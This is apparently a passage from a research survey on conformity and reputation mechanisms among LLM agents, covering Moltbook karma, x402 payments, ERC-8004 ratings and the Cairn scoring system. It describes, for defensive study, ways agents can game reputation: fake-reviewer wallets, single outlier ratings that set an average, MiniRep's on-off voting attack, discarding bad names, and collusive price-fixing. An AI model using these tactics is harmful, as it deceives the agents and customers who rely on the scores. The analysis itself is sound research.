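If a study compared the expert panel only with the request to double-check, the experts would appear to account for 69 percentage points. Compared with the bare statements, they account for 13. Attributing the statements to numbered people made them less persuasive than giving no speaker at all. Hu and Qu therefore argue that experiments on conformity need a speaker-free control, which keeps the asserted answer but removes the speaker. Only the difference from this control measures the speaker's influence.

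The models did not simply copy any text, since they gave up only 15.2% of their correct answers when the lines named an option that did not exist. Bare statements of the correct answer fixed 63.1% of wrong ones. In a separate test with two of the models, a single bare statement was more persuasive than a single named speaker (91.6% versus 51.3%), and six repetitions were still more persuasive than six different speakers (74.7% versus 62.7%). Several agents repeating one claim may therefore sway a model even if they all got it from the same source.

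The models had at most 9 billion parameters and answered without reasoning, so the share of the influence that occurs even without a speaker could be much smaller in current systems. An earlier experiment in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) had no identifiable speakers and told agents only what percentage of their peers disagreed. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion when more than 70% disagreed, while GPT-4o mini did so even when only a minority disagreed.

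Soffer and colleagues' comparison between groups and Wang's comparison between challengers both keep the message the same while changing the speaker, so this objection doesn't apply to them. It does apply to the overall levels of conformity in both studies, because neither included the message without a speaker.

Experiments that use records of past rounds need a further control. In KAIROS, a history of full agreement also shows the model giving the same answer as everyone else four times in a row, and the model may be continuing that pattern, as in the experiments on memory length. Keeping the history but replacing the peers with strangers in the final round would show how much of the effect depends on the speakers being the same peers as before.

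### Karma on Moltbook

Moltbook, where Hua and colleagues studied gossip, seems a natural place to study reputation outside the lab. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the site opened in late January 2026, and agents' votes on one another's posts count toward a public score called karma.

Agents with more karma tend to have more followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers, compared with 0.25 between number of posts and followers, and interprets karma as a sign of trust. But followers may also produce karma, because a post that more agents see can collect more votes. Older accounts have also had more time to gain both.

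Other evidence suggests that the votes mean little. *Form Without Function* (2026) concludes that they "carry little signal" and that much of the activity is automated. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents ignored feedback on their posts and hardly adapted to the agents they talked to, and that no agent stayed influential for long.

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and that their posts then drifted away from their stated personas. Votes could affect how much agents write without steering them towards what earned the votes, which would be consistent with both findings. Even a clear response to votes would not show whether readers find authors with high karma more convincing. Votes also reward posts that others like, whether or not those posts are accurate.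 Showing readers the same post with randomly assigned karma would directly test whether karma influences them.

### Records earned over many questions

In most of these experiments, the researchers wrote the record themselves. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), the record came from the agents' performance. Six agents answered 80 questions, and each agent read one passage per question. Two agents always received relevant passages and the other four always received irrelevant ones, but nobody knew which agents were which. Before each of three revisions per question, an algorithm chose whose answer an agent would read. The algorithm learned from whether the revised answers were correct.

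After 40 questions, the researchers either kept or erased the record the algorithm had built up. When they kept it, agents consulted another well-informed agent about 5 percentage points more often with Qwen3-32B and 4 points more often with Gemma 4 31B. Their final answers did not measurably improve, and the results make a gain of much more than one point on a 100-point scale unlikely. One possible reason is that each well-informed agent had only one of the two relevant passages. The language models also never saw the record, so it could affect whose answer they read but not whether they believed it.

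Language models can learn poorly from experience when they choose for themselves which peer to rely on. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated each of 50 tasks to one of two peers. They usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and stayed with it, even though it was often the worse one. A standard algorithm mostly found the better peer. *Σ-Mem* (2026) proposes a separate memory of each peer's reliability that adjusts how the model judges that peer's answers.

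Some newer models handle evidence about a partner well when the rules are explicit. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios in which they had to decide three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The prompts stated the costs and how the partner's performance could change. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 97% of scenarios, while the other models did so in 57 to 82%. The weaker models often detected the evidence but bought too much protection. Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, bought a test in 29 of 32 situations where the test was not worth its cost.

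These are decisions about delegation, and each lasts only three steps. No study appears to have let language-model agents earn a reputation for accuracy over many rounds of discussion and then measured how much that reputation changes their listeners' opinions. Such an experiment would need questions with known answers, listeners who learn those answers after each round, and speakers who differ in reliability. Swapping the speakers' names late in the experiment would show whether listeners respond to a speaker's record or to the arguments.

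## The case for reputation mechanisms among AI agents, premise by premise

The case for building reputation systems for AI agents runs roughly like this:

1. Agents will often meet strangers whose interests conflict with theirs.
2. Without some mechanism that prevents it, they will defect.
3. They will deal with the same partner too rarely for direct reciprocity to work.
4. A shared record of past conduct can make cooperation pay.
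5. Agents can read such a record and act on it.
6. Someone can tie the records to lasting identities and keep them honest.

In most experiments with language-model agents, researchers take premise 6 for granted because they fix the agents' names and control who can write to the record. In an open market, nobody does this by default.

### Strangers who defect

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal assistants that want the same holiday accommodation for the same dates. One could give way in return for a payment, so each has a reason to exaggerate how much its user wants the accommodation. Tomašev and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

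Some agents already seem to trade with each other. A protocol called x402 lets software pay for each request to a web service, usually in digital dollars, and public blockchains record the payments. *AgentValve* (2026) reports over 160 million such payments in the year before June 2026, and more than 550,000 registered agent identities by October.

These counts are poor evidence of real trade. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 137 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain over 280 days. In 21% of them, the money returned to the payer's own wallet or moved around a closed loop, and in another 64% it stayed within a group of linked wallets. Of the $44 million that changed hands, between $190,000 and $20 million may have been independent trade. Premise 1 is a forecast, so a small market today does not refute it, but these counts do little to support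 it.

The evidence for premise 2 is stronger, since recent models nearly always defected when Tewolde and colleagues tested them in one-off dilemmas. But the prompts told the models to maximise their own points, and Pal and colleagues found that this instruction alone can stop a model from cooperating. Agents in real markets also rarely meet without any mechanism. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli point out in *Tempting the Agent* (2026) that conventional platforms can suspend accounts, demand verified payment details and rely on contracts. Premise 2 is most plausible for agents that pursue their owner's profit where nobody can sue or exclude them.

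### How rare are repeat dealings?

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected data on 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026. In 51.1% of buyer–seller pairs, the buyer paid the seller only once. Of 136,646 buyers in a 90-day period, fewer than 3% bought anything in the following 30 days.

But a count of pairs doesn't show how much trade takes place inside long relationships. Those buyers made about 179 payments each on average, so a minority of pairs probably accounts for most of the payments. An owner can also give an agent a new wallet for each task, which makes an old customer look like a new one. The circular payments that Ling and colleagues found probably distort these figures too.

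Reputation can work even if most pairs never meet again, because it requires only that the agent with the reputation keeps trading. A seller with a thousand one-time customers has a reason to treat each one well if the next customer can read what the last one reported. A buyer that appears only once has no such reason, so Premise 3 supports reputation for sellers better than for buyers.

### Using a shared record

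Premise 4 is true as a claim about what is possible. In the donation game, a public record can make it in a player's interest to help strangers, although it does not guarantee cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove more generally that if every player prefers some outcome of a game to a one-shot equilibrium, a reputation mechanism can make that outcome an equilibrium.

The evidence for premise 5 is mixed. Agents made good use of public gossip in Zhu and colleagues' donation game, but much less use of the records in *CoopEval*. Real records can also be much harder to interpret than experimental ones. ERC-8004, a standard for blockchain registries that launched in January 2026, gives each agent an identity to which almost anyone can attach a rating. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 173,000 registrations and 155,000 ratings from its first few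 months on three blockchains.

Each rating is a number with a free-form label, and the standard sets no scale. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" had a median of 4 and a mean of 37, because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100. Other "ratings" were revenues in dollars. Even a reader who reasons carefully cannot judge conduct from an average of such numbers.

### What a record belongs to

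A person's past and future conduct come from the same body and, mostly, the same character. An AI agent consists of a model, instructions, memory, tools and a name, and its operator can change each of these separately. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) asks whether an agent whose model is replaced has "migrated or died", and whether two processes with the same memory are both the original.

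A reputation system can work without solving that puzzle, but only if an agent's old record still predicts its conduct and someone loses something when the record turns bad. Common changes to an agent affect these two conditions differently.

| Change | The record | The agent's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the agent | Every copy can claim it | Similar at first, then diverges with the copies' memories |
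| The operator renames it | Lost | Stays the same |
| The operator rewrites its instructions | Stays | Can change at once |
| The operator replaces its model | Stays | Can change, even with the same memory |
| The owner sells its identity | Goes to the buyer | Depends on what the buyer runs |

The last row describes a real possibility, because an ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token and ratings refer to the token's number.

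*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. That shows which copy did what, but a session may end before it has built up any record. Pooling the records of all copies is more informative. Copies of one model with the same instructions are more alike than employees of one firm, so one copy's conduct is good evidence about the others until their memories diverge.

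Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested how an agent's behavior changes when only its model changes. They gave three models the same persona and invented memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each agent then faced workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields, chose an action, and responded to a challenge to that choice. Gemma 4 31B followed the rules in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8%.

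Moving the agent from Gemma to GLM would more than double its rate of violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%. The difference between Gemma and DeepSeek was barely statistically significant, without a correction for multiple comparisons, and DeepSeek and GLM did not differ measurably. Asking the agents would not have revealed these differences, because agents running on all three models promised firm compliance in every run. The persona and memories raised compliance by 5.8 percentage points with Gemma and had no measurable effect with the other two models. A memory that changes an agent's behavior under one model may therefore have no effect under another.

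An agent can even change without its operator knowing. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), some long-running agents resumed a conversation and seemed to continue it normally, but identified themselves as the underlying model's default assistant instead of their assigned persona.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) suggests that a change of model should cancel earlier evidence and trigger new tests. This protects customers from outdated records, but it also makes honest operators rebuild their records after every upgrade, which gives them a reason to hide upgrades or avoid them.

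### Discarding a bad name and cashing in a good one

Recall the seller with a 90% chance of another sale each time, whose future honest sales are worth 9 points. It would not cheat for an extra 5 if that ended its business. Now suppose that it can register a new name and resume normal business after missing n sales. Cheating then costs it only

9 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

points in lost sales. This is 4.7 points for seven missed sales and 5.1 for eight. To deter the seller, the market has to keep new names out of business for at least eight sales, and honest newcomers have to wait just as long.

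Gatta and colleagues model this choice in more detail. In their model, an agent attracts more business if it has a better score and a longer history behind that score. In each period it can serve customers honestly, or take a share of the money it handles and restart from a worse position. A better reputation gives the agent more future income to lose, but also more money to steal. Gatta and colleagues derive conditions under which the second effect is larger, so that the most reputable agents are the most tempted to steal.

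One remedy is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. Suppose a cheating agent can take 60% of the money it handles, an honest one earns a 5% fee, and tying up a deposit costs 2% of its value. If one ignores the cost of good service and of re-entry, cheating stops being the better choice within a single period once the deposit exceeds

(0.60 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.02) ≈ 56%

of the money handled. A smaller deposit may be enough when the agent also has future business to lose. Either way, the deposit makes honest work more expensive.

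An agent can also exploit a good score without leaving. *MiniRep* (2026) considers groups of agents that vote on an answer, where agents that did well before get more weight. Three malicious agents can outvote seven honest ones if each has more than 7/3 times an honest agent's weight. They alternate between earning that weight and using it, which the paper calls an on-off attack.

### Fake reviewers

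ERC-8004's built-in summary is a plain average, and it accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would stop this attack but not false praise, since one additional top rating was enough to lift the median agent to 90. Posting a rating typically cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and five and a half cents on Ethereum.

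The registry does not let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can rate them from a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose wallets had received their first funds from the same source. This flagged 59 to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no ratings left.

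Shared funding does not prove fraud. Ling and colleagues note that legitimate wallet providers also fund many customers' agents from one account, so some of these reviewers may be independent. The lack of evidence behind the ratings is harder to excuse. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a payment record nor a task link to show that the reviewer had used the agent.

Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring such evidence, using medians instead of averages, and limiting each reviewer's influence. Proof of payment alone would not stop an owner that pays itself through fake buyers. Ramji and colleagues designed the rating method Anduin for this problem. When a buyer that already pays provider P considers a newcomer, N, another buyer adds to N's rating only if it has paid both N and P. If an attacker owns N, its fake buyers can pay N at almost no cost because the money returns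 to the attacker, but they have to spend real money at P. N's rating therefore cannot exceed what the attacker actually spent, no matter how many fake buyers it creates.

Ramji and colleagues calculated the cost of putting a fake provider at the top of the lists of 813 buyers. It was $8,259 with their best method, or 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with $358 with a common method that counts shared customers. Both methods ranked the buyer's actual next provider first about 23% of the time, so the added security barely reduced accuracy. But deceiving only the largest buyer cost $291, about 2% of that buyer's spending. Their method also treats payment as approval, so a cheated customer's first payment counts as much as a satisfied customer's.

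### Computing a score in Cairn

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, September 2026) presents Cairn, a working system in which an agent looks up a score before using something and submits a rating afterwards. Cairn covers data sources and software tools as well as agents. This matters for the argument because a rating of an unreliable database gives other agents useful information, even though the database has no incentives that a bad rating could change.

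Each entry has two numbers, α for good evidence and β for bad, which both start at 1. A rating s between 0 and 1, with weight w, adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β. The share of good evidence is μ = α/(α + β), and the amount of evidence is n = α + β − 2. Cairn then computes a confidence c = n/(n + 3) and a final score

cμ + (1 − c)/2.

The score stays close to 0.5 when there is little evidence. Any amount by which α and β exceed their starting values halves every three days. This is a version of the Beta reputation system, named after the probability distribution that α and β describe.

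The table shows an invented example in which an agent receives three good ratings (1) and one bad rating (0), all with full weight. On day 6, its owner adds ten false ratings of 1.

| | α | β | μ | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rating | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Day 0, three good and one bad | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Day 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
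| Day 6 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Day 6, after ten false ratings | 11.75 | 1.25 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Day 9 | 6.38 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Day 12 | 3.69 | 1.06 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

One dishonest rating has little effect, since a single 0 lowers an unrated agent's score only to 0.46. But ten false ratings raise both the score and the confidence, because the formula counts ratings rather than independent raters. The effect fades, so the owner has to keep submitting false ratings to maintain it.

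Fading also helps agents that deserve a bad reputation. Ten ratings of 0 lower an unrated agent's score to 0.18, but after 12 days without new ratings the score is back up to 0.48, so waiting helps the agent almost as much as registering under a new name.

### Cairn's tests

Chard and colleagues simulated honest and dishonest agents that rated one another, using a slightly more cautious formula with 5 in place of 3. The final scores of agents that sometimes failed differed from their true success rates by only 0.017 on average. The system caught 95% of the agents that worked well at first and then turned bad. Once caught, such an agent got little work, so the evidence against it faded. Other agents then tried it again, and each time somebody's task failed before the system caught it again.

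Colluders who praised one another and slanderers who gave everyone else a 0 did little damage as long as they were a minority. But as the slanderers approached half the population, nearly all honest agents ended up with bad reputations. An honest majority is hard to ensure in a market where one owner can create any number of raters. Xiong and colleagues flagged a majority of reviewers on each of the three blockchains.

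Detection also depended on how agents used the scores to choose partners. When they chose at random or in proportion to the scores, the system identified almost all agents that always gave wrong answers. The F1 score, which is at most 1 and falls with missed detections and false alarms, was 1.00 for random choice and 0.94 for proportional choice. It fell to 0.07 when agents used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, because nobody tested the suspected agents any more. This need not mean more harm, since an agent that is never chosen can't give anyone a wrong answer. But an unrated agent has a confidence of 0, so the rule also excludes every newcomer.

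A separate test used 933 real ratings of 218 tools and data sources. Given only a description of a task, Cairn listed the right entry among its first five results 65% of the time. For entries with mostly bad ratings, it did so 34% of the time. An agent that searches by task may therefore miss the warnings unless it looks up the tool by name.

In a test on real agents, Chard and colleagues had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65 and 10% below 0.35. The ratings were almost uncorrelated with karma (0.02), which adds to the evidence that Moltbook's votes mean little. A second model's ratings correlated well with the first's (0.85).

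This shows that models can rate comments consistently, but it is weak evidence for premise 6. The researchers supplied all the ratings, so nobody had a chance to cheat. The low-rated agents mostly wrote lazy or self-promoting comments but got fairly high marks for good faith. The study did not check whether a low rating predicted later misconduct.

### Registries and legal owners

Other proposals try to make identities last. *TessIndex* (2026) would give agents, tools and services permanent identities with their commercial record attached. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) goes further and proposes admitting an agent to a market only after linking it to its owner's verified legal identity. A bad record could then follow the owner even if they renamed the agent, copied it or changed its model. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes linking an agent to a person or company from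 revealing who that is, so the link need not be public.

Knowing an agent's owner ensures that somebody is held liable for the agent's bad conduct, if the law allows for that. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Knowing the owner does not tell a customer how well the agent works, and it cannot make an old record predict a new model's conduct. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to say whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale.

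Legal identity is also a problem for the argument as a whole. If a customer can find and sue an agent's owner, contracts and fines become possible too, which weakens premise 2. The best reply is that small sums are usually not worth suing over, and the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent.

### Harmful cooperation and exclusion

Cooperation among agents can hurt everyone else. Suppose two sellers both profit from high prices, but each could gain by undercutting the other. They are in a prisoner's dilemma where keeping prices high counts as cooperation. A shared record that helps sellers avoid "defectors" would then help them punish anyone who lowers prices, and a high cooperation rate would mean that customers pay more. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore calls for systems that search trading records for price-fixing and other collusion. Letting only customers rate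 sellers would also help, as long as sellers cannot pose as customers.

Protection against fake identities also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. In Anduin, a new provider has no rating until a buyer tries it, and a new buyer gets no recommendations. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, limits newcomers' influence until they build a record. A market could reserve some small jobs for unrated agents, but dishonest owners would use new identities to take those jobs too.

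Reputation can also concentrate influence. Agents with good scores get more work, which brings more ratings and makes their position more secure. Reviewers can become powerful too. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings, covering 4,310 agents. If a market also lets high scores determine votes, as *Deliberative Curation* does, early participants may end up judging their later competitors.

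Other mechanisms may work better than reputation where they are available. In *CoopEval*, contracts and mediators produced much more cooperation than reputation did, though the software enforced every agreement perfectly. In a real market, an escrow service can hold a payment until an evaluator approves the work, which protects a buyer even from a stranger. Ramji and colleagues object that such services can charge a minimum of around a dollar, a hundred times the typical payment. But a buyer who risks only one cent can afford to try an unknown seller and remember the result.
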